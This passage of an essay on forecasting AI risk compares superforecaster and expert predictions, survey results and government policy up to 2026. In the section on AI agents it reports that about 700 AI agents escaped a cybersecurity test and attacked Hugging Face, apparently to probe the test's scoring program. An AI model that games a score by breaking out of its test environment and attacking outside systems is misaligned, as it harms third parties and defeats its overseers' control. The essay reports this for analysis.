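They disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be as well as when it would arrive. Rose Hadshar, who described the AI results with the Institute, reported a later survey of some of the participants. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and the median expert put it at 6 percent. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. People who thought the danger was small could still think governments and charities were spending too little on it.

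The experts were not typical of their field. According to figures quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent.

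The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
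| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than an even chance, but the experts did better. How much better depends on whether the results were separate surprises. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column suggests that the evidence favors the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four results reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the averages suggest a ratio closer to 2.5 to 1. The second figure is more realistic because the same advances raised all the scores.

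The forecasters expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not just pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Any government office could have used such a rule to check what its advisers said about AI.

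Forecasters who made accurate short-term predictions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than other forecasters. The superforecasters' errors on mathematics are therefore a good reason to doubt their confidence that AI would progress slowly, but they do not show that the 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk was too low.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the fall of 2023 and heard from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that expected dates had moved much earlier in a little over a year, while the average estimate of the danger had fallen.

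| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines are 50% likely to be able to do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which they are 50% likely to be able to do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad effect | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad effect | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who put that probability at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

The date for tasks moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A government relying on surveys alone would have seen almost no change for six years and then a jump of 13 years. The 2022 date is a year later than the one AI Impacts first published, because it corrected some of its calculations.

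Researchers disagreed about how to respond to faster progress. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent said slower than the pace at the time and 38 percent said faster. But 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its summary is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Officials who waited for the results would have received opinions about two years old.

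In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had also given 2050 when surveyed in 2013, although they were asked about a less demanding kind of machine. A central forecast that AGI is several decades away is therefore still respectable among experts in 2026.

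The same panel thought the danger depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. For a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median was 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public.

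Some people who build AI are more alarmed. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton said that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk.

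*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed that November favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This looks like a large increase from the 35 percent who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

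### What AI agents have done

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a system can complete about half the time. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. The tasks are tidier than most real jobs, but nobody who called AI agents a distant prospect in 2016 could have expected this within ten years.

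AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than researchers expected. In 2023 they thought AI was about 22 years away from proving theorems fit for the top journals. By September 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), people were already using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

The incident most relevant to Russell's argument took place in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They had no malice toward Hugging Face. Like the vacuum cleaner that empties its own container, they were pursuing a score in a way nobody had intended. This case is strong evidence against Brooks's view that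 a machine would need hostile intentions to be dangerous.

It also supports Garfinkel's expectation that people would notice misbehavior in weaker systems before it became catastrophic, although they noticed late. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect a series of manageable accidents could both have predicted an incident like this one, so it does little to settle which group is right. No AI catastrophe has occurred. The evidence since 2022 counts heavily against confident claims that highly capable AI was far off or that loss of control was science fiction, but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

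### How governments changed course

Official language on AI changed within a year of ChatGPT's release. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A few days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs above a certain size. Such a rule would have been hard to design in 2016, but it came about eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

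Governments also commissioned a regular scientific review, which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts disagree about the extent and timing of advances. It also warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly, and that researchers don't know whether better methods will make them predictable. The White House could have reported similar disagreement in 2016, since its own footnote recorded how widely experts' estimates varied.

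The change was uneven. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. Concern returned in 2026. In March, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and on June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face.

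Britain's experience shows how long preparation can take. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. When Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the responsible department had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models, 21 months after the National AI Strategy promised to assess the long-term risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November and published its first test results in May 2024, about 13 months after the government promised the money.

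Defenders of waiting can fairly call 13 months quick, but the institute could hire people whom companies and universities had already trained and use methods that others had spent years developing. A government that had started in 2016 would have had fewer trained people and methods to draw on, though it might have helped to train those people and develop those methods.

Testing a system is also much easier than controlling it. In 2016 nobody had a good estimate of how long it would take to learn to control highly capable AI. Ten years of research later, Hinton still says nobody knows whether people can coexist with superintelligent machines. Earlier public funding might not have solved the problem, but officials who thought the work could wait until AGI was close were assuming it would take much less than a decade.
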